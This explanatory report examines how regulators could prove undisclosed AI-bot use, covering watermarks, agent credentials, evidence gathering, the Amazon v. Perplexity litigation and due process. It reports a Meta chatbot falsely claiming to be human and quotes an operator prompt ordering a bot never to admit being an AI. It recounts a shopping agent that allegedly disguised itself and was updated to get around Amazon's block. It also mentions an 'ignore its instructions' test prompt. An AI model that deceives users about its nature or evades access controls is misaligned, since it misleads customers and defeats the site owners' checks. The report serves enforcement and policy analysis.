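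For images, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs, the Code generally requires both signed metadata and a watermark that people can't perceive. The watermark is meant to survive if the metadata is lost. Free-form text, such as a chat message, can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words).

Most replies from the supplement account would be shorter than that, so a provider could comply fully with the Code and leave those replies unmarked. Anthropic says it goes further by watermarking all text from its supported models, although some older models may not mark text reliably if a developer changes certain settings.

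Providers that sign the Code must also offer a tool that detects their marks. They may limit access to text-watermark detectors to verified experts, because those detectors can give misleading or low-confidence results. But regulators, police, journalists, researchers and some others must get free access with no limit on requests. Anthropic's detector is in a private preview for such organizations. Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide, but the Code implements EU law, so it is less clear what a prosecutor in California could demand.

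Several details of the Code would help a regulator in court:

- Anyone using a detector can download a digitally signed result. It contains at least a hash of the submitted content, an identifier for the detection tool and the time. The hash lets a court confirm that the provider tested the same messages that the regulator filed.
- The result has to state, where technically feasible, whether it came from metadata, a watermark or something else, so a style score shouldn't pass for a watermark match.
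- A provider that replaces its detector must make sure the new one still finds old marks. If it shuts the detector down without a replacement, it must give it to the authorities. This partly solves the problem of vendors retiring the version that produced a flag.

The provider must delete the submitted text immediately after testing it, so the regulator has to keep its own exact copy. Changing a single character would change the hash. A signed result need not include the threshold or the false positive rate, so the regulator would have to request them separately.

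The rate matters because the Code asks providers to demonstrate "low error rates" on varied samples but leaves them to decide what counts as low. A provider might reasonably accept a false positive rate of 1%. If the test also caught 90% of bots, a positive result would give the supplement seller a 64.7% probability of being a bot, the same as the style detector in the running example.

Checking a text with many providers' detectors raises the risk of a false match. A regulator that doesn't know which model wrote the messages may try every detector it can. If it runs 20 independent detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate, the chance that at least one will match a human's text is 18%. With the 0.0025% threshold that Dao and colleagues recommend for a 1% target, and assuming good keys, the chance would be about 0.05%. The Code requires signatories to make their watermark detectors work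 together by 2 February 2027, for example through a shared tool or a public signal that indicates which detector to use. Such a signal would reduce both the number of tests and the paperwork.

*Forensic detection* means inferring AI origin from the content itself, without a mark, as GPTZero and Pangram do. According to the Code, these methods were not mature enough when it was published to meet the quality requirements of Article 50(2). Providers may still add them for content that has lost its marks, and may restrict the results to experts.

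An accused seller's lawyer will quote that passage. The regulator can answer that the drafters were deciding whether providers could meet their own duties this way, and that a tool too unreliable for that can still be useful as one piece of evidence. Both points are fair, but it would be awkward for an EU authority to fine someone based mainly on a method that the EU's own Code calls immature.

### Credentials for agents and for people

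A watermark marks the text a model writes. Other systems identify the agent that sends a message or visits a website, or confirm that a human is involved. The table shows what each would establish.

| Credential | A valid one shows | It does not show | Who may lack one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed web request (Web Bot Auth) | The holder of a published key signed this request | Who instructed the agent, or whether customers knew about it | People using ordinary browsers, and agents that don't sign |
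| Agent identifier | An issuer has a record of an agent with this number | That this agent sent the message, unless it also signed it | People, and any agent outside the scheme |
| Wallet credential | An issuer vouched for the agent's identity or its authority to act for someone | That the agent stayed within its authority | People, and agents whose operators never applied |
| Personhood credential | Someone who passed an issuer's check approved its use | That this person wrote the messages | Bots, and people who can't or won't get one |

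**Web Bot Auth**, which engineers at Cloudflare and Google began drafting in 2025, uses an existing internet standard called HTTP Message Signatures. An agent's operator publishes a public key at a known web address and keeps the matching private key. Each time the agent contacts a website, its software signs a short statement that includes the site's name, the key's identifier and an expiry time. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature.

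A signed request is much better proof of identity than the line of text in which a browser normally names itself, because anyone can type a false name there. Someone who intercepts a signed request might reuse it before it expires, but a site can prevent this by accepting each signature only once.

If the supplement seller used a commercial agent that signs its requests, the social network's logs could show that an agent's browser submitted 190 of her last 200 posts. That would be direct evidence about whether substantially all of the account's activity is automated, which no text watermark can establish. Some doubt would remain because certain services let a customer take over the agent's browser and type by hand. The signature would also normally identify the company that runs the agent service, not the seller. Her customers would never see it, so it couldn't replace the notice that Article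 50(1) requires.

Unsigned requests prove very little, because ordinary browsers don't sign theirs. An agent posing as a person can omit the signature. Amazon has accused the AI company Perplexity of disguising its shopping agent as an ordinary browser.

**Agent identifiers** would work more like license plates. In 2024 Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving individual instances of AI systems their own IDs, which could link to information about the system and who is responsible for it. License plates are useful because a public office keeps the register and the police can spot copies. Agent IDs would similarly need a trustworthy registry, and a signature to stop other agents from copying them. A customer complaining about the supplement account could then give the regulator a number to look up.

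The European Commission suggests a more official version in its Guidelines. EU countries are introducing digital identity wallets, which hold electronic statements signed by an issuer, and the Commission has proposed a similar wallet for businesses. An issuer could sign a statement that a certain agent may sell supplements for a certain company. The agent would present the statement at the start of a conversation, and the customer's software could check it. Of all the credentials in this section, this one comes closest to naming the party responsible for disclosure. But the Commission mentions it only as an example of how agents might identify themselves where feasible, and an operator who wants a bot to pass for a person won't use it.

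**Personhood credentials** let people prove they are human, rather than identifying AI. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues described the idea in 2024. An issuer, perhaps a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. The person can then prove to a website that she holds a valid credential without revealing which one. Each site sees a different pseudonym, so it can limit her to one account, but sites can't combine their records to track her across the web.

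This could make it much harder to run ten thousand fake accounts. It would help less in a disclosure case, because the supplement seller could obtain a credential honestly, attach it to her account and let software write every message. The credential would show that a human is behind the account, which nobody disputes, but the legal questions are what she automated and whether she told her customers. The privacy protections also mean that a regulator generally couldn't use the credential to find out who she is.

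### What a mark leaves open, and what a missing one means

Suppose the provider of a language model confirms that the supplement account's messages carry its watermark. The messages might come from an undisclosed bot, but the seller might also have used the model to translate them, hired an agency that uses AI, or copied product descriptions from a supplier. Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing that identifies a user, an organization or a conversation. The watermark also doesn't show whether the account displayed a notice, because a bot that did would produce the same match. A match is good evidence that the model generated the text, but the regulator still has to prove who was responsible and what they failed to disclose.

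A missing watermark is even weaker evidence, and if anything it slightly favors the seller. Suppose half of all bots produce text with a detectable watermark and no humans do. In the scan of a million accounts, the unmarked group would then contain 10,000 bots and 980,000 humans, so an unmarked account would have about a 1% chance of being a bot instead of 2%.

Even if honest AI companies now mark their output, unmarked text that reads like a machine's does not prove that an operator removed the mark. That inference assumes that a machine wrote the text, which is what the regulator is trying to prove. The only evidence for it would be the writing style, so the regulator would again be relying on an ordinary detector.

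People will be more tempted to suspect the unmarked when the mark is a personhood credential, because a missing credential does make it somewhat more likely that an account is a bot. Even so, most accounts without credentials could still be human. If a platform had 980,000 humans and 20,000 bots, and 90% of the humans but none of the bots had credentials, which is an optimistic assumption, the accounts without credentials would be 20,000 bots and 98,000 humans. About 83% of them would be human. For a missing credential alone to imply a 95% probability of a bot, about 99.9% of humans would need to have one.

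A rule that treated those accounts as suspect would require 98,000 people to prove they are human, often by giving up some privacy. Many would lack a credential for ordinary reasons, such as having no passport or suitable phone, or not trusting the issuer. Disclosure laws put the duty on whoever runs the bot, but a regulator who starts from the missing credential makes people who have never run a bot explain themselves.

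## Building a case that does not rest on the detector

A regulator needs much less evidence to start an investigation than to prove a violation. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the US Supreme Court held that an agency may demand information "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated", if the demand is within the agency's authority, reasonably specific and relevant. A 64.7% chance that the supplement account is a bot is easily enough for suspicion. The regulator can use the flag to decide whom to examine, then look for evidence that would support a case without it.

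The order of the steps matters. Some records disappear within weeks, and a seller who hears from the regulator too early can delete others.

### Choosing accounts and preserving evidence

A scan that flags 27,800 accounts produces far more leads than a consumer protection office can follow. The regulator might start with flagged accounts that have drawn complaints, make health claims and take payments. Selecting an account this way proves nothing against its operator. It also misses operators who evade the detector, so the regulator should open a file on a good complaint even if the detector didn't flag the account.

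Before contacting the seller, an investigator should save the profile, the posts and the page code, note the time, and calculate a hash of each file so that a court can detect later changes. These copies can prove that the profile carried no notice that day. Customers can supply the private messages they received, though they may have deleted one that contained a disclosure. Neither source shows who or what wrote the messages.

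The regulator should then ask the companies that hold the account's records to keep them. Under the US Stored Communications Act, a government body can require a communications provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, and for another 90 if it asks again, while it obtains a subpoena or court order. This doesn't recover records the company has already deleted, and the US has no general rule on how long social networks must keep logs. OpenAI's published terms have generally allowed it to keep developers' prompts and replies for up to 30 days, and some customers can arrange for no storage. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, but only for high-risk systems, which don't include ordinary sales chatbots.

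### Test conversations

If a known company runs a chatbot on its own website, the regulator can often prove a missing disclosure without a classifier. An investigator opens the site in an ordinary browser, starts recording the whole screen before the first message, and has a conversation. The company will rarely dispute that the chatbot is automated, so the regulator mainly needs to prove that no disclosure appeared, which the recording shows.

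One conversation may not be enough, because companies test different page designs on different visitors and may show a notice only in some regions. If the notice is missing from 10% of sessions, 20 independent tests have an 88% chance of including at least one of those sessions. The investigator should vary the device and location, and turn off any software that might hide a banner. A recording doesn't prove the intent that California's BOT Act requires.

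Testing the supplement account is harder because the regulator doesn't know what is behind it. Suppose 20 investigators each send it a different question at once, and each receives a relevant 60-word answer within ten seconds. A person typing 60 words a minute would need 20 minutes to write those answers. That speed is strong evidence of automation, and it doesn't depend on the style of the replies. Prepared answers could explain some of the speed, so the investigators should ask questions that no seller would expect.

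Trick questions are less reliable. An investigator might tell the account to ignore its instructions and write a poem about cranberries. Some bots will comply, but careful operators can block such requests, and a human might also write the poem.

The investigator should also ask whether the account is human. A false "yes" is useful evidence, but it doesn't prove that the operator meant to mislead. The Meta chatbot that claimed to be "the real deal" shows that software can give this answer even under a label identifying it as AI. To find out whether the operator told the software to lie, the regulator needs the operator's instructions.

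### Demanding records

The FTC can issue a *civil investigative demand*, which requires documents, written answers or testimony before any lawsuit. California's Attorney General can issue investigative subpoenas for similar purposes. If the recipient refuses, the agency has to ask a court to enforce the demand.

The most valuable document is probably the set of instructions the seller gave the language model. Instructions such as "You are Anna, a nurse from Fresno. You have slept well since March. Never admit to being an AI" would be strong evidence of automation and of an intent to mislead about both identity and content.

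| Who holds the records | What to ask for | What it can prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social network | Login times, internet addresses and the application that submitted each post | Who controls the account and how much of it software runs | US law restricts what a civil regulator can get |
| AI company | Customer details, prompts and replies | Which customer generated the messages | It may have deleted them, and the regulator must know which company to ask |
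| Payment processor | Legal name, bank account and sales | Who receives the money and how many people bought | It doesn't show automation |
| Seller | Instructions, software bills and approval logs | Automation, intent and human review | She may delete the records or refuse to produce them |

The Stored Communications Act lets a regulator subpoena a social network for an account holder's name, address, session times, IP addresses and payment method. The Act generally reserves more detailed logs for criminal investigations unless the account holder consents. Networks normally insist on a warrant before releasing private messages, and a civil regulator can't obtain one. The regulator can instead ask customers for their copies of the messages, or demand that the seller download her own account data.

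In the EU, Regulation 2019/1020 on market surveillance lets national authorities demand documents and technical information, inspect premises, and obtain products under a cover identity to test or reverse-engineer them. The AI Act extends these powers to AI systems and allows remote inspection and testing. An authority could therefore buy a subscription to the sales agent that the supplement seller uses and check whether it discloses by default that it is an AI. The Act's rights to see training data and source code cover only high-risk systems, so they wouldn't normally help with a disclosure case.

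These records matter most for mixed accounts. A seller who says she reviews every draft should be able to show when the software produced each one and when she sent it. If her account sent 4,000 messages in an eight-hour day, she had an average of 7.2 seconds for each, which is enough to approve a two-word reply but not to check a paragraph of health advice. Long pauses and substantial edits in the logs could also clear her, although the logs can't show whether she was paying attention during the pauses.

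### Finding the operator

The easiest way to identify an anonymous seller may be to buy something. A test purchase gives the regulator a merchant name, a payment processor and perhaps a return address. Records from the processor and the social network can then show whether the person who receives the money also controls the account. Either set of records might lead only to a shell company or a hired assistant. An account that posts political messages and sells nothing leaves no payment trail.

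Foreign operators are a more serious obstacle. According to the European Commission, the AI Act covers foreign providers if people in the EU use their systems' output. It also covers foreign deployers who foresee that use, which can include someone who posts a deepfake on the open internet. But a company that only runs the social network is not a deployer.

A regulator with jurisdiction over a foreign operator may still be unable to collect a fine. The Act requires foreign providers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, but not providers of ordinary chatbots. Regulation 2019/1020 lets authorities restrict access to a website when nothing else will remove a serious risk, but a missing AI notice would rarely qualify. The FTC can share information with foreign agencies and investigate on their behalf under the US SAFE WEB Act of 2006. That helps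 only if an agency in the operator's country wants to act. Otherwise the regulator may have to rely on the network or payment processor to cut the operator off.

### When silence counts as evidence

After these steps, the regulator should invite the seller to explain. She may produce old drafts, name an employee who answers messages at night, admit that she uses a bot, or not reply.

Silence is stronger evidence of a bot when fewer innocent people would also stay silent. Suppose the regulator emails every flagged account, and 80% of bot operators ignore the email, but so do 40% of humans, who think it is a scam. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the probability that an account is a bot from 64.7% to only 78.6%. If the regulator formally serves the demand, and 80% of bot operators still ignore it but only 5% of humans do, the ratio is 16 and the probability rises to 96.7%.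 This assumes that whatever caused the flag doesn't also affect whether people reply. Non-native English speakers, for example, might be easier to flag and more nervous about answering an official letter.

California's Evidence Code lets a judge consider a party's failure to explain or deny the evidence against her, but it forbids drawing any inference from the use of a legal privilege, even in a civil case. False advertising is a misdemeanor in California, so the supplement seller could plausibly claim the privilege against self-incrimination. She would be safer refusing to answer by claiming the privilege than ignoring the case.

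Federal law offers less protection. In *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed a prison disciplinary board to draw an inference from an inmate's silence, but his silence alone could not support a finding against him. Companies can't claim the privilege against self-incrimination. A seller who trades under her own name may be able to refuse to hand over business records if producing them would itself be an incriminating admission, but she generally can't if she runs the shop through a corporation.

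Fines under the AI Act would probably count as criminal under the European Convention on Human Rights, so the right to silence matters there too. *John Murray v. United Kingdom* (1996) permits an inference from silence when the evidence clearly calls for an explanation, but not a conviction based solely or mainly on silence. Twenty simultaneous detailed answers call for an explanation, but one flag from a style detector probably doesn't. In *DB v. Consob* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that authorities can't penalize individuals for refusing to give answers that could expose them to a punitive sanction. Companies get narrower protection under *Orkem v. Commission* (1989), which requires them to provide facts and documents but not to admit an infringement.

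Shifting the burden of proof to a company is easier to justify when the company admits it provides an AI system. The European Commission expects providers that haven't signed the Code of Practice to show how they meet the marking rules, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and access. This is reasonable because providers have the design documents. It would be much less reasonable to make the supplement seller prove that she is human because a detector flagged her.

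### Fake comments and fake followers

New York's investigation of fake public comments shows how much business records can add to a case that starts with suspicious text. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that stopped internet providers from favoring some traffic. The data scientist Jeff Kao found about 1.3 million comments that looked like one template with synonyms swapped in. Thousands of people also told the New York Attorney General's office that someone had used their names.

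Neither finding showed who was responsible. The office obtained emails, planning documents, invoices, bank records and data from the companies involved, and in May 2021 it reported that nearly 18 million comments were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry had spent $8.2 million, partly on marketing firms that were supposed to find people willing to comment. Those firms mostly fabricated the consent, producing about 8.5 million fake comments. Three of them paid a total of more than $4.4 million, and three others settled for $615,000 in 2023.

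The office also traced 7.7 million comments supporting net neutrality to a 19-year-old college student who used automated software and made-up names. Investigators had good evidence that another 1.6 million comments were fake, but they could not identify the source and so had nobody to hold responsible. The penalties were for fabricated consent and misused identities, so the office never had to prove that software wrote the comments.

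A test purchase helped expose Devumi, a company that sold fake followers. In 2017 the *New York Times* paid it $225 for 25,000 Twitter followers. Roughly the first 10,000 looked like real people, and some copied a real person's name and photograph. New York's Attorney General settled with the company for $50,000 in January 2019. That October, the FTC obtained a $2.5 million judgment against the company's owner, suspended on payment of $250,000.

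In its complaint, the FTC counted more than 58,000 orders for fake Twitter followers. A company's sales records are much better evidence than a bot score for each follower, because the company knew what it was selling. But this seller was a business with customers and invoices, and an operator who builds one bot for herself may leave few such records.

### Ticket bots

As the FTC quotes it, the Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, or BOTS Act, prohibits anyone from circumventing "a security measure, access control system, or other technological control" that enforces ticket rules. A person who gets around a purchase limit by hand can therefore violate it, so despite the act's name, the FTC does not have to prove automation.

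The FTC brought its first three cases in January 2021, against New York brokers that it said had bought more than 150,000 tickets. The brokers agreed to pay $3.7 million, according to Robertson's *FTC fines three ticket scalping companies for illegally using bots*. The FTC alleged that they had used automated buying software, hidden their IP addresses, and created hundreds of accounts under false names.

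In August 2025 the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland ticket broker, and three of its executives. The complaint alleged that the firm used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert, which had a limit of six tickets per buyer. That averages 5.6 tickets per account, so each purchase could look normal on its own, and the evidence was in the connections between the accounts. The National Consumers League noted that this was only the second time in nearly a decade that the FTC had enforced the BOTS Act.

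Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, cites a September 2025 suit against Live Nation and its subsidiary Ticketmaster, in which the FTC alleged that Ticketmaster's internal review had found five brokers controlling 6,345 accounts. In July 2026 the agency settled with Elite Events, a Georgia broker that had allegedly used hundreds of fictitious accounts, virtual credit card numbers and services that hide a user's internet address (Interspace Music's *Ticket Broker Elite Events Settles FTC BOTS Act Allegations for $300,000*). The proposed penalty was more than $10.7 million, but most of it would be suspended after a $300,000 payment because the defendants said they couldn't afford more (MyChesCo's *FTC Targets Ticket Broker Over Bulk Buying Tactics*).

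These cases suggest that disclosure laws would be easier to enforce if they prohibited specific acts, such as removing an agent's built-in disclosure, that a regulator could prove from software settings. A ban on removal wouldn't help against an operator who built a bot without a disclosure.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The best-documented dispute over an agent that didn't identify itself is between Amazon and Perplexity. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves. A browser normally identifies itself in its *user-agent string*, a line of text it sends to each website. In a complaint filed on 4 November 2025, Amazon alleged that Comet sent the same string as Google Chrome, so its assistant looked like a human customer.

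According to the complaint quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon's engineers "spent significant time conducting a forensic analysis of network traffic and browser data" and isolated a browser fingerprint that distinguished Perplexity's Comet agent from ordinary customers. Amazon blocked the agent with a technical barrier on 19 August 2025. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Kaba (2025) wrote on Amazon's behalf that Perplexity released a new version within 24 hours to get around the barrier. Kaba also told Perplexity to preserve its documents.

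The Chrome string is weaker evidence of concealment than it seems. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains that many websites disable features for browsers they don't recognize, so new browsers have a legitimate reason to resemble a popular one. Chrome's own string contains "Mozilla" and "Safari". If Amazon's account is right, the update is better evidence, because it suggests that the fingerprint had identified the right software and that Perplexity knew Amazon objected.

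Amazon also had evidence beyond the fingerprint. Perplexity advertised what the assistant did, and the complaint says that its chief executive didn't deny that Comet was using the store without identifying itself. The companies had argued about agents since November 2024, when Perplexity agreed to stop placing customers' orders through Amazon accounts that it managed. With this much evidence about the product, the fingerprint's false positive rate hardly mattered, though it would have been very important if Amazon had sued individual shoppers because their sessions matched.

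Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law, rather than a disclosure statute. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found that Amazon was likely to win, because the user's permission didn't authorize an agent that Amazon had forbidden. She ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's protected systems and delete the customer data they had collected there, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold just before it was due to start (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)).

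On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. Its reasoning depended on how the assistant works, which Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes in detail:

1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions on how to navigate the page.
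4. The browser on the user's computer carries them out.

The federal anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization. The court held that "whoever" means a person and that Perplexity's assistant is a tool, so the user accessed Amazon. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, whereas Power Ventures, a company that lost an earlier case, had used its own systems to make messages appear on Facebook directly. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminally liable for shopping with an agent. It treated the California claim like the federal one because California's law also focuses on the person who gains or causes access. It also found Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm weak.

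The court limited its ruling to computer access and left open contract and tort claims. It wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the result might differ for an agent whose maker's servers contact a website directly.

The ruling doesn't decide who is "using a bot" under California's BOT Act. A court that reasoned the same way would treat the supplement seller as the user and her software vendor as the maker of a tool, which fits the Act's wording. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on McCarthy's post, thinks a provider could still become the legally relevant actor if it does enough to facilitate its users' activity, but nobody yet knows how much is enough. In the EU, Article 50(1) avoids this question by putting the duty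 on the provider.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). Later that month Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If server records do contradict the description on which the court relied, they could matter more to the case than the fingerprint that first exposed the agent. Amazon also blocked Meta's new assistant, Muse, which Amazon says doesn't identify itself either.

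## Protecting people wrongly identified as bots

Suppose the woman behind the supplement account is real and writes every message herself, in plain, repetitive English. A regulator that acts on the detector's flag alone could fine her. The social network could close her account, and she would lose her customers, her reviews and perhaps her only copy of the messages that would clear her. Even without a fine, a public label reading "automated account" would hurt her sales, since people buy from her partly because she says the product helped her sleep.

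People wrongly identified as bots can lose time and money even if they clear their names. The detector in the running example flags 9,800 humans. If the regulator writes to all of them and each spends three hours on a reply, together they lose 29,400 hours, or almost 15 working years. A dispute that reaches court is far more expensive. Orion Newby, a student, persuaded a court to annul a university's finding that he had used AI, but his mother told Newsday that the family spent six figures on legal costs.

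### How much procedure has to come first

Under the US Constitution, a government that takes someone's property must usually give notice and some chance to respond. The test for how much procedure is enough comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which weighs three factors:

- the private interest that the official action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure takes it away by mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would probably help;
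- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the safeguard.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a state agency decided that George Eldridge had recovered from his disability and was no longer eligible for benefits. The Supreme Court held that he was not entitled to a full hearing before the payments stopped. But the agency had procedures for telling recipients its tentative conclusion and reasons, summarizing the evidence, letting a representative see the whole file and inviting a reply. Eldridge would also have received the missed payments if he had won later. An agency that fined people on a detector's result alone would offer none of these protections, so *Mathews* gives it little support.

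A prosecutor enforcing California's BOT Act has to go to court, where the seller gets a hearing anyway. The test would matter more under a law that let an agency issue fines itself. The seller's interest would then be her money and her reputation, because a fine amounts to an official finding that she deceived her customers. The risk of error would be 35.3%, the share of flagged accounts that belong to humans.

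Suppose a two-hour human review of each file costs $200 and clears 80% of the people wrongly flagged as bots. Reviewing all 27,800 files would cost about $5.6 million and spare 7,840 people, at a cost of roughly $710 per person spared. That is well below a single $2,500 penalty, so the review should come before the penalty.

Reviewing every file beforehand makes less sense when the penalty is a temporary label. If the label costs an honest seller $50 a week and lapses after two weeks, prior review would cost $710 to save her $100. A quick check afterward, for sellers who object, makes more sense. If the label stays up until somebody removes it, her losses pass $710 in about 14 weeks, and checking first makes sense again. The Supreme Court doesn't calculate costs this exactly, and it warned in *Mathews* that more is at stake than weighing costs. Still, a flag that is too weak to justify a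 fine can be enough to justify a short label.

In the US, labeling an account as a bot, with no further penalty, might not trigger due process protections. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police had circulated a flyer naming a man as an active shoplifter, and the Supreme Court held that damage to reputation alone does not deprive someone of liberty or property. A person wrongly labeled as a bot would have a stronger claim if the law also required the network to suspend labeled accounts.

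In *Mathews*, the agency's reversal rate was 58.6% when counting only decisions that people had appealed at a certain stage, but 3.3% overall. The U.S. Supreme Court treated these figures as relevant but not controlling. A bot regulator could make its error rate look low by including findings that nobody appealed in the denominator. If 200 of the 27,800 flagged operators appealed and 120 won, the regulator could report that appeals overturned only 0.4% of its findings, although 9,800 were wrong.

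The Court thought written replies were enough for Eldridge partly because disability decisions usually depend on medical reports, which doctors can explain on paper. The parties in a bot case can argue about error rates on paper too. But if the seller says she read and approved every draft, the outcome may depend on whether the decision-maker believes her, so she should be able to speak to them.

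### When a federal fine needs a jury

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in "suits at common law", the kind of case that English courts of law once heard. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this right covered an investment adviser after the SEC had found in an in-house proceeding that he committed securities fraud and imposed a $300,000 penalty. The Court relied mainly on the remedy, because traditionally only a court of law could order a payment meant to punish or deter. It found confirmation in how closely securities fraud resembles ordinary fraud.

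If Congress copied the BOT Act and let a federal agency impose the penalties, *Jarkesy* would very likely apply, since the Act targets knowing deception. A federal version of AB 410, which has no intent requirement, would be a closer question. The Court did not overrule *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which allowed an agency to decide claims unknown to the common law, such as breaches of workplace safety rules. A duty to disclose a chatbot may be new enough to qualify. *Jarkesy* does not help a seller whom California sues, because the Seventh Amendment does not bind the states.

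The Supreme Court narrowed the practical effect of *Jarkesy* on 4 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) may issue penalty orders without a jury because nobody has to pay them until the government wins at a jury trial, where the agency's findings carry no weight. Interest doesn't accrue on an unpaid order, and the FCC can't hold the order against the recipient in its other proceedings.

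A bot regulator could use the same model, but it might work badly for small sellers. AT&T and the other carriers paid penalties of between $12 million and $80 million before challenging them, and Justice Thomas thought they had believed in good faith that they had to pay. The owner of a supplement shop is even more likely to think an official order requires her to pay. Even if she knows she can wait, the government has five years to sue her. A fair order would state on its first page that she owes nothing unless a court rules against her.

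### When a score counts as a decision

Due process rules in the United States do not bind a private social network, which can close a seller's account without a hearing. European law covers private networks and restricts decisions made only by software.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A fine clearly qualifies. Losing an account that someone relies on for income probably does too, but a two-week bot label may not. The law makes exceptions for explicit consent, decisions necessary for a contract, and decisions authorized by a law with suitable safeguards. Only the last exception would plausibly cover a regulator's fine. The law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* reports that the EU's Court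 of Justice reads Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, as the National Law Review's *CJEU rules GDPR prohibition automated decision making applies credit scoring* recounts. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated the probability that a loan applicant would repay, and a lender had turned her down. SCHUFA argued that the lender made the decision. A regulator might make a similar argument, that its detector only produces a number and an official decides.

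Like a credit score, a bot score is a probability that one organization calculates and another acts on. If an official approves nearly every flag, the company that runs the detector may be the one making the decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The ruling concerned credit, so it may not extend to bot scores, but Hamburg's data protection commissioner linked it the same day to AI systems that prepare decisions for people (DataGuidance's *Hamburg*). The GDPR protects only individuals, so a seller who trades through a company might not be able to use it to contest a fine against that company.

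This protection could become weaker. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the European Commission wants to replace the general ban on automated decisions with looser conditions. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports that member states dropped the change in an early compromise draft.

For decisions by the social network itself, the EU's Digital Services Act adds three remedies:

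| Article | What the network must do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 17: reasons | Explain a removal, demotion, suspension or payment block, including the facts it relied on and any use of automated tools | Does not cover deceptive high-volume commercial content |
| 20: complaints | Accept free complaints for at least six months; qualified staff must supervise the answers, which can't rest on automation alone | Small platforms are generally exempt |
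| 21: outside settlement | Engage in good faith with a certified dispute body, which normally decides within 90 days | The body's decision isn't binding; small platforms are generally exempt |

The Act's preamble gives bots and fake accounts as examples of the manipulation covered by the exception to Article 17. A network that has wrongly classed the seller as a bot could therefore conclude that it owes her no explanation, and without one she may not know what mistake to correct. She could still complain under Article 20 if she realizes the network has made a decision against her. A label that leaves her posts fully visible may also fall outside Article 17, whose list of restrictions doesn't mention labels.

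Under Article 21, the network pays the dispute body's fees if she wins, and she normally doesn't have to pay the network's costs if she loses. But she can't use these articles to appeal a regulator's fine. She has to do that in court, and the AI Act requires judicial remedies and due process when authorities use their power to fine.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

From late 2013 until August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to identify benefit fraud and, in many cases, to decide that a person had committed it. The software compared claims with employers' records. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that people stopped checking once they found work. Someone who didn't answer within about ten days could receive an automatic finding of fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits,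 plus interest.

In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency accused Grant Bauserman of taking benefits he wasn't entitled to and of deliberately misleading it, and demanded $19,910. He protested online and on time. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) recounts that the agency forwarded his protest for a hearing, the hearing office sent it back, and the agency seized his tax refund anyway in June 2015. The agency didn't look at the information he had submitted until September, when it declared its findings "null and void" and returned the money. Another claimant, Teddy Broe, faced a demand for more than $8,000 and wrote that he had never received the agency's earlier messages.

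According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, and the best-known figure about the system, that it was wrong 93% of the time, comes from a review of 22,427 cases that the computer had decided without human involvement. The 93% is a share of accusations, not of all claimants, so it isn't a false positive rate. It means the automatic findings had a positive predictive value of about 7%.

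WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports that in a later, broader review, the agency re-examined more than 62,000 cases, reversed about 44,000 and refunded $20.8 million. No one in that group had appealed their penalty. So a regulator can't treat a lack of appeals as a sign that its findings are accurate, or a missed deadline as an admission. Some people whose fraud findings were reversed may still have been overpaid by mistake.

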